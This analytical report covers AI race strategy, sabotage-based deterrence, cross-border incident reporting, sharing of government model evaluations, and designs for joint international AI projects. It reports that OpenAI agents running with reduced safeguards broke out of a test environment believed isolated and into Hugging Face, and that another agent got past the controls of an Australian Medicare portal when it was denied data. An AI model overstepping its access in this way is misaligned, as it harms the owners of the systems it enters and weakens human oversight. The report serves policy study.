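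Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan follows similar reasoning. Amadori and colleagues quote his proposal that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on its spread and rules on safety. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know they couldn't win. An offer made earlier, when both sides still had a chance, would give them a reason to stall.

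Defenders of a race can also point out that some states break their promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The United States had already given up its own programme, but this did it little harm because nuclear weapons still protected it. If superintelligence could overcome every other weapon, a state whose rival cheated would have nothing left to protect it.

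The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that a big lead produces a deal. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Superintelligence might give its owner a much greater advantage than a small stock of early bombs did, but rivals would then also have more reason to attack before it was ready. Aschenbrenner hopes that his offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage, but the offer comes only when victory is clear, and a rival that expects to lose can attack before then.

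The plan also depends on the United States winning the race. Amadori and colleagues note that the plan's supporters treat China as a serious contender and don't confidently predict an American victory. If the supporters are wrong about who can move fastest, they will have helped start a race that leaves China with the decisive lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states' willingness to attack each other's AI projects can be a source of stability. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a rival has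 to act before the superintelligence exists, so it has to know when one is coming.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference or a cyberattack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning and, at the extreme, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might make governments police their own developers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that this could be better than a race because mutual deterrence slows both states, whereas a racing state tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

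States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These precedents are not very encouraging, because North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway and the cyberattacks only delayed Iran. The Allies were also already at war with Germany, and neither Iran nor North Korea could harm the United States as much as China could.

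Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe how Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, while debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. But temporarily interrupting a cloud service is much easier than stopping a superintelligence project that a government has spread over many sites and defends with its own forces.

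The most serious objection is that each side may be unable to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two kinds of mistake. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or American spies might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. Something like the second mistake happened in January 2025, when senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them.

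Faster progress would leave less time to correct such mistakes. A government that thought its rival was a few weeks from success could risk losing everything by waiting for better evidence, or it could attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, might attack first. If development were spread across many laboratories, spies would have more places to watch. The purpose of spying is also ambiguous, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

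AI could also make covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI-driven surveillance and stronger defences protected the main projects, states might have only missiles left to threaten each other with. A government can deny a cyberattack and its victim can ignore it, but a missile strike is too visible for either.

Deterrence also requires each state to believe that holding back will keep it safe. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the regime includes limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against its rivals' development. If the United States threatened Chinese laboratories while its own companies kept developing AI, China would gain nothing by stopping. MIRI also stresses that both sides need to be able to detect some level of progress early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence, but nobody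 has established what that level is.

Supporters reply that states would be tempted to sabotage superintelligence projects with or without a doctrine. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* traces the tension to the attempt to build superintelligence and presents MAIM as a way to manage it. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that every part of the proposal reduces it. Communication and verification would help prevent false alarms, while better sabotage tools would make each side more afraid of the other. The proposal also calls for building data centres far from cities, which would save civilian lives in an attack but might make a government more willing to order one.

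### A diagram of the competition

Clancy and Naugle try to map the whole contest with system dynamics, a method for studying how quantities feed back on one another over time. Their model is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. In one loop, growing use of AI creates a shortage of chips, which prompts investment, and after a delay the new chips allow more growth. If the investment comes too late, the shortage stops the growth. Similar loops cover electricity, water, data and skilled workers.

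The loops run at different speeds. A country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks the electricity to run them, and more chips would help little. When Clancy and Naugle add a second country, growth in either country's AI power can prompt the other to invest more. Each also gains a reason to attack whatever resource its rival is shortest of. A country with chips but little spare electricity may therefore need to guard its power stations as carefully as its laboratories.

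The diagram can help a government find bottlenecks like these, and it shows how a race could sustain itself once begun. It can't show how fast any of this would happen or which loop would dominate, because it contains no equations and Clancy and Naugle haven't yet built the simulation they plan.

The diagram is also not evidence that a race is coming, because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power and leads to strategic competition. States in the diagram can build up their own resources or damage a rival's, but there is no loop through which they could come to trust each other. The diagram leaves out efficiency improvements too, although R1 had already surprised Washington by needing much less infrastructure than American models.

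### Are governments racing towards superintelligence?

Companies are certainly pursuing AGI, but the evidence that governments are is much weaker. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that all the major American laboratories had named AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Amadori and colleagues cite the head of Alibaba as calling AGI his company's primary objective.

China's official slogan is "AI Plus", which means using AI in industry, public services, government and science. The Cairo Review concluded in June 2026 that China was using industrial policy to get economic growth from AI, and that its laboratories did not resemble an old-style weapons complex. Chinese companies also kept publishing the weights of strong models. A government that expected sole possession of the best model to decide the country's fate would probably have stopped them. But the government may have let them continue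 because a country that is behind can use free models to weaken the leader's business, and Beijing could still close off later models if Chinese companies caught up.

In the United States, a congressional commission called for a race to AGI in November 2024. A month later, Katzke and Futerman found that the idea had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy, which still aimed mainly for a general technological advantage over China. By December 2026 the language had changed more than the policy. The White House accord on "super intelligence" was voluntary, and the force with the same name existed to consult and plan. No public programme had gathered the country's frontier laboratories and chips into one effort. Nvidia was still shipping chips to China in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the government believing that those chips would decide its survival.

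The public record suggests that both governments want to lead in AI and see it used widely, and that they let companies pursue superintelligence with few restrictions, although a secret project could exist.

If most of the benefit comes from using AI throughout the economy, a country a few months behind can still do well, which weakens the incentive to race. In the two-state example, the payoff for restraint against a racer might then rise from 0 to 3. If the payoff for racing alone stayed at 3, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

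Two governments could still end up in a race that neither had chosen. An AI company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one month and train a frontier model the next. These companies talk openly about building superintelligence, and a foreign government that doesn't believe they are independent of the state may mistake their ambition for state policy.

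## Safety research, evaluations and incident warnings across borders

Governments that don't want to race could still fail to share information about dangerous AI. Officials classify information out of habit, two institutes can spend months building the same test, and a warning can sit in the wrong inbox. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents accessed computers without permission in two incidents, which show how news of an AI accident travels in practice.

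### How news of two intrusions got out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and data for developers around the world. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that the intruders were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards in a test environment it wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the press calling the models "rogue" because they think the word shifts blame away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to contain the test.

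Both companies are American, so no warning had to cross a border. But the disclosure led OpenAI to begin reviewing its agents' past activity, and the company found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The website was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. When it couldn't get unpublished data from another health agency, it tried the portal and found a way past the controls. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records.

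Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November. They date the breach to 19 June, Australian time, whereas KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) had given 18 July. News of it then spread as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
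| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review covering billions of past agent runs |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare | A daily check of a public mailbox, where OpenAI's email had arrived about 36 hours earlier |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Contact with Services Australia |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers | A regular catch-up meeting |
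| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator | Calls and messages within government |
| 24 September | The public | The prime minister's press conference |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It then took 29 days to write to Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government took the remaining nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

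A better contact could have saved most of the nine days, and a legal deadline most of the 29. Neither would have shortened the first 54, because nobody had yet checked what the agent had done, and even a programme willing to report its accidents can't do so if it doesn't look for them.

### Would a closed state programme have disclosed them?

Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so the attack would have become public whoever had built the agents. But a closed programme could have chosen not to disclose its role. The Medicare breach could have stayed secret altogether, because Australian systems hadn't detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why they hadn't.

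OpenAI had reason to admit what had happened, because Hugging Face had already raised the alarm and customers and regulators would have reacted badly if they had found out later. Officials in a state programme would find a similar incident harder to disclose. They would have to admit that their government's system had broken into another government's computers, which looks like espionage whatever the agent was trying to do. Disclosure would also reveal something about the system's abilities, and classification rules would let officials keep quiet.

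Governments have kept quiet about comparable dangers. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a serious flaw in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 other hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

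An American state programme might have warned Australia more directly, because the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together. Someone could have telephoned the Australian Signals Directorate instead of emailing a public mailbox. But the Australian public might never have heard about it, and a country without such close ties might not have got the call. A closed programme would probably have warned an ally privately but not a rival. This is a judgement about incentives, because no state programme is publicly known to have been in that position.

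The victim of an incident may want secrecy too. Services Australia's head of cyber security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The government also withheld the full report of its own review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

### Who has to report, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that companies could decide whether to report breaches by their agents. Both said they would welcome a law requiring such reports, according to the Saudi newspaper *Okaz*. Under a disclosure framework introduced in September, OpenAI would reportedly publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve.

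On 10 November Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Accepting the recommendation did not create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government also announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

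Such a law could work well against OpenAI, which has customers in Australia. It would have much less effect on a foreign developer that does no business there, and almost none on a foreign government's programme, because states are generally immune from one another's courts. A national reporting law can therefore achieve less as more AI development moves into state programmes.

Incident reports can also fail to reach other countries even when a developer obeys the law at home. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but does not require that office to warn anyone abroad. If each country writes its own rule, a developer whose agent strays into systems in five countries could have to file five reports, with different deadlines and definitions of an incident.

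The Medicare email also shows why it matters who receives a warning. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to the address where Services Australia takes such tips from the public, which is a normal way to report a software flaw. The agency's staff treated it as one, confirmed it and rated its impact "low", which was sensible for the flaw itself. But the more important news was that an AI agent had broken in without anyone asking it to. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body best placed to assess that, learned of it only on the ninth day. An official in the minister's office asked whether the institute was involved and was told it was not.

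Governments agreed a convention on nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl. It requires states to warn any country that radiation from an accident may reach, and to name a contact who can receive such warnings. AI has no general equivalent, although the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A first warning about an AI incident would need only to identify the developer and the affected system, state whether the agent was still running, and give the phone number of someone who could stop it.

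### Ten institutes and their tests

An existing international network of government AI institutes could keep such a list of contacts, but it works on testing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The new name followed a meeting in San Diego at which Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

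The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tries to stop countries from building the same tests in incompatible ways. In its first pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three standard tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The network describes how each team recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Even small choices like these can change a score. For example, a team that cuts off long answers may mark the model wrong on questions it was about to get right, and a team that allowed longer answers would then report a more capable model.

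Later exercises were broader. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one that examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The same countries led another on AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

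Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first best-practice document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes consistent scoring from consistent prompting. Evaluators who compare models should always score answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak.

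The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare were failures of agents' behaviour, so the first agreed guidance omits the tests most likely to have predicted them. Members plan to focus on agents' capabilities next.

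The way institutes report results can also suggest differences that the evidence doesn't support. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives an example in which one institute reports that a model answered 83 of 100 questions correctly and another reports 87 for a rival model. The margin of error on the first score runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so the results don't show that the second model is better, but a minister who saw only the two scores might conclude that it is.

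### Testing a rival's model

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what governments can learn about a foreign model without help from the developer's government. Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model.

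The first of the two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

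The second test used the simulated company network on which Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The network had no defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would probably be harder to attack. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

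The assessment shows the value of public access more than the value of open weights, because it came out four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The agencies apparently tested a hosted version, and they explain that the hosting limited which tests they could run. Earlier British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are better evidence for open-model advocates who argue that published weights let other states inspect a rival's work. UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were out, and Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

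When a government tests a model by running its published weights on government machines, the developer doesn't see the test questions and can't change or withdraw the model during the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testers and developers both need to keep some things private, and that existing arrangements protect testers least. Published weights largely solve the testers' privacy problem. They also let researchers examine the model's internal calculations and check how easily further training removes its safeguards.

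But a government can't learn about a developer's accidents, failed tests or unreleased models from published weights. The Medicare agent was an internal system without the usual public safeguards, and the agents at Hugging Face also had reduced safeguards. Tests of OpenAI's public models could easily have missed both problems.

The arrangement is also one-sided. American and British agencies can test the best Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best weights private and don't offer their models in China. The Cairo Review describes suspicion in Beijing of American safety measures, and joint assessments that rank Chinese models against American ones could therefore add to it, even if the measurements are sound.

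Kimi K3's single success also shows that repeating another country's test can be useful. If the model's true success rate is 10 per cent, an institute that makes ten attempts has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰), and might wrongly conclude that the model can't complete the attack. If three institutes each made ten attempts and pooled their results, the chance of seeing no successes would fall to about 4 per cent. If they didn't share results, each would still have a 35 per cent chance of seeing none, so governments lose more by withholding results from one another than by repeating a test.

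### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Test questions about making biological weapons can teach someone how to make them. A detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards can show others how to do the same. And if developers train on published test questions, a high score no longer shows what a model can do. The Canadian guide accepts these reasons but recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

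*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also sorts findings by audience but starts from the opposite default. It would share them more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. This caution is reasonable for biology, because a mistaken disclosure could be catastrophic and could not be undone. Applied to every subject, the same rule would keep much harmless information secret, since it is difficult to be highly confident that a finding could never help anyone do harm.

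The results of American pre-release tests are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed on its merits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in August 2026 that this leaves room to suspect favouritism whether officials approve a model or restrict it, though it accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret. A foreign hospital or power company using the same model is even worse off, because it has no representative who can ask to see the results. Nagar and Eaves (2026) warn in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that the technical information many governments receive may be months or even years out of date. Among other remedies, they propose that countries join arrangements such as the one between CAISI and Britain's institute.

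Rivalry gives governments a more difficult reason to withhold safety research. Training models on human ratings began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful and therefore more profitable. A country that shares such a method helps its competitors. Thorough testing raises a similar problem, because finding the limits of what a model can do often means finding better ways to use it. But withholding a safety method may leave a rival's AI agents harder to control, and those agents can reach computers in other countries. The case for sharing is strongest when a method makes accidents much less likely but adds little capability.

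Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, concludes that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The risks described here suggest roughly this division:

| Information | Who could have it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of an incident, its date and whether it is over | Those affected at once, and the public soon after | Others can check their own systems |
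| A software flaw that nobody has fixed | The system's owner and the software's maker | Attackers could use it |
| Test methods, settings and margins of error | Everyone | Others can compare and repeat results |
| Evidence that a training method leads models to deceive or exceed their instructions | Usually everyone | Other developers may have the same problem |
| Test questions | Vetted institutes, and often only some of the questions | Models could train on them, and some are dangerous |
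| Ways round a model's safeguards | The developer and vetted institutes | They work as instructions for misuse |
| Safety methods that also make models more capable | Case by case | A rival gains whether or not it uses them for safety |

Much of the useful information is in the low-risk rows. Other developers could learn from the Hugging Face incident that a supposedly isolated test may not be isolated, without learning how the agents got out. Moonshot similarly warned in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. It published this warning for everyone, including its American competitors, with no obvious disadvantage to itself.

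Some secrets also become safe to reveal over time. A software flaw matters much less once users have installed the fix, and an institute can publish old test questions when it replaces them. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Governments could set a similar deadline for publishing their findings about AI models and require an official to justify each extension.

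## Building advanced AI jointly across countries

Besides sharing warnings and test results, governments could build advanced AI together. The simplest argument for this is that they could share the cost. Suppose five states can each spend 10 units on AI and a frontier system costs 40. None can afford one alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay 8 and keep 2.

The sum assumes that all five pay. Any four could cover the cost, so each state has a reason to withhold its money and hope that the others build the system anyway. If two states do this, the other three have only 30 and they can't build it.

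The case for building AI jointly also assumes that every state can use the result. Suppose secure access is worth 12 to each state, so paying 8 for it is worthwhile. The computers have to be in some state's territory, and that host could cut the others off. If another state thinks the chance of this is more than one in three, it should not contribute, because its access is then worth less than 8 on average.

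The partners could spread the computers across several countries, but this may be inefficient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. If the five states' costs rose by the same factor, they would need between 68 and 92 units. They would also have to pay for the next system. The cost of frontier training has been at least doubling each year, so even with the computers in one place, a year later they would need at least 80 units, and so at least three more partners of the same size.

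The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). All other countries together have about 10 per cent, half of it in the European Union. The blueprint still concludes that these countries could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their compute, data and researchers.

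### Four designs

Proposals for joint development differ most in who joins, who votes, who holds the model weights, and whether anyone else may train frontier models.

| | Research centre like CERN | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Mainly European states | Any state that accepts the ban on outside projects | Nine founders, then other states and large companies | The United States, its democratic allies and Western companies |
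| Who votes | Undecided; CERN's member states have one vote each | Unspecified | States, in proportion to investment; the US has 52 per cent of the equity | The US decides and consults the others |
| Who holds the weights | Undecided | The consortium, at a secure site | Each founder holds part of an encrypted copy | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states |
| Outside frontier projects | Allowed | Banned | Members need permission above a size limit | Legal, but last in line for the best chips |

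European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members pay according to national income. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. Belfield accepts the comparison between CERN and a joint AI project on cost but not on security, because frontier AI has many more military uses than particle physics. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

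The physicist Giorgio Parisi recently proposed a "CERN for AI", with the support of Italy's Democratic Party. Il Riformista's *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi* reports that it would be a public research centre for EU countries and possibly Britain and Switzerland, costing €700 million to €1 billion a year at first. A single frontier model could cost more than that by late 2027, so the centre could do plenty of useful research but could hardly compete with OpenAI.

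*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes ending the competition to develop advanced AI by allowing only one organisation in the world, MAGIC, to do it. Member states would order cloud companies to block large training runs and would keep chips away from countries that refused to join. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and move on to stronger ones only if it could make these provably safe. Any state could join and share the benefits, but few people would see the research. Staff would work isolated from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

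Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the joint project. GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that much, and South Korea's A.X K1 probably used about twice as much. The ban would therefore cover the kind of models that companies and national programmes already build. The limit would also have to fall as better methods let developers do more with less compute.

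In *Taking control* (2023), Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC would put dangerous AI under democratic oversight. But they give no voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. These are serious gaps in a plan to give one organisation a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

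### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone, but it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

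In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a satellite system, and let the president appoint three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. The members jointly owned the system, invested capital in it and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

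Each country's votes depended on its expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (A starting share of 61 per cent would fit these rules better, since 61 × 0.83 is 50.6 and 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9.)

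The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

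The Americans got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems. Intelsat had already achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### Intelsat for AGI

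Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history, while warning that many of the details are probably wrong. The draft keeps Intelsat's small founding group, weighted votes, private contractors, returns for investors and interim agreement. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry.

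The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept to the rules. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, although companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

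The two-thirds vote might not restrain the United States much. If only the founders voted, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent. If other countries bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of 90 votes and need only eight more. Counting founders is a stronger check, because it would need five of the other eight to agree, whatever their investment.

Forethought would also divide control of the technology. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

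Forethought doesn't name a method for this, but secret sharing is a standard one in cryptography. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one point on the line. Two holders together can draw the line and read off the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it. If the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine, any six founders could recover the key, but five could not.

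This protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy them. The other founders would have to use their kill switches before the host disconnected them.

Members could not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and GPT-5 probably falls well below it. The treaty would therefore restrict future models much more than existing ones, so companies should find it easier to accept.

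Two features of Intelsat don't carry over well to AI. Its members had free access to the technology, whereas Forethought wants to keep the weights from nearly everyone. And a global satellite network needs ground stations in other countries, so the United States had to get some foreign consent, but it could use a powerful AI system at home without any. Forethought replies that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since it can't make the best chips without Dutch machines and Asian factories. This gives those countries a strong bargaining position, but only until the United States has enough chips or can make its own.

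### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes something closer to a defence programme, modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. The American company Lockheed Martin led the work, and countries that paid more got more technology and earlier access. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

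A US-led partnership of allies and companies would begin with one jointly funded cluster and one frontier model, and would build larger ones only if the pilot succeeded. The computers would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. Allies would either use the model online or receive its weights through licensed bodies that could adapt it for local use. Private projects would still be allowed, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. The partnership would resell those chips when the next generation arrived.

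Belfield ranks this against a private and a national project on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people accept it as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Security: outsiders can't steal the model | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety: careful testing comes before use | Allied | National | Private |
| Little harmful racing | Allied | Private | National |
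| Peacefulness: low risk of instability or war | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse by whoever runs it | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility: it could really happen | Private | National | Allied |

If first place counts as 1 and third as 3, the allied project's ranks total 10 and the others' total 16 each, but these totals mean little. The allied project ranks last for feasibility, which may matter more than its five first places because a project that never happens has no benefits.

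The rank for peacefulness is the hardest to defend. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president couldn't secretly persuade several allies and companies to join one. But in his design the president wouldn't need to persuade them, because the US government makes the decisions and the computers are in the United States. Allies can complain or leave, but probably not before an attack they don't know about. The same problem weakens the case for giving the design the top rank for resistance to misuse.

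China would also lose access to chips that private companies such as Nvidia want to sell to it. A partnership that bought all the best chips would look more threatening to Beijing than several companies competing for Chinese customers.

Belfield's argument about evidence is better. A joint project has to tell its members when it will train a model and how much compute it will use, and it could pass some of this information to China. A second, secret project would also become harder to hide as the investment grew. This may justify ranking the allied project as more peaceful than a national one, but I'd rank private companies above both unless the allies had a real veto.

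Whether the allied project ranks second for security depends on who gets the model's weights. If allies only use the model online, the project is nearly as secure as a national one, though more foreigners work on it. If nine countries each hold a copy of the weights and each copy has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. Several well-guarded private companies could have a lower combined risk than that.

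### Countries left outside

A joint project reduces rivalry among its members, but it can increase rivalry with countries outside it. Belfield accepts that adversaries could see such a project as a threat to their security and even to their systems of government. The partnership he proposes would deliberately keep China away from the frontier of AI development.

Forethought tries to make exclusion less painful. A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. China could join later, though not as a founder. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but the founders would then depend on Taiwan's TSMC for their chips while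 Taiwan had no founder's vote.

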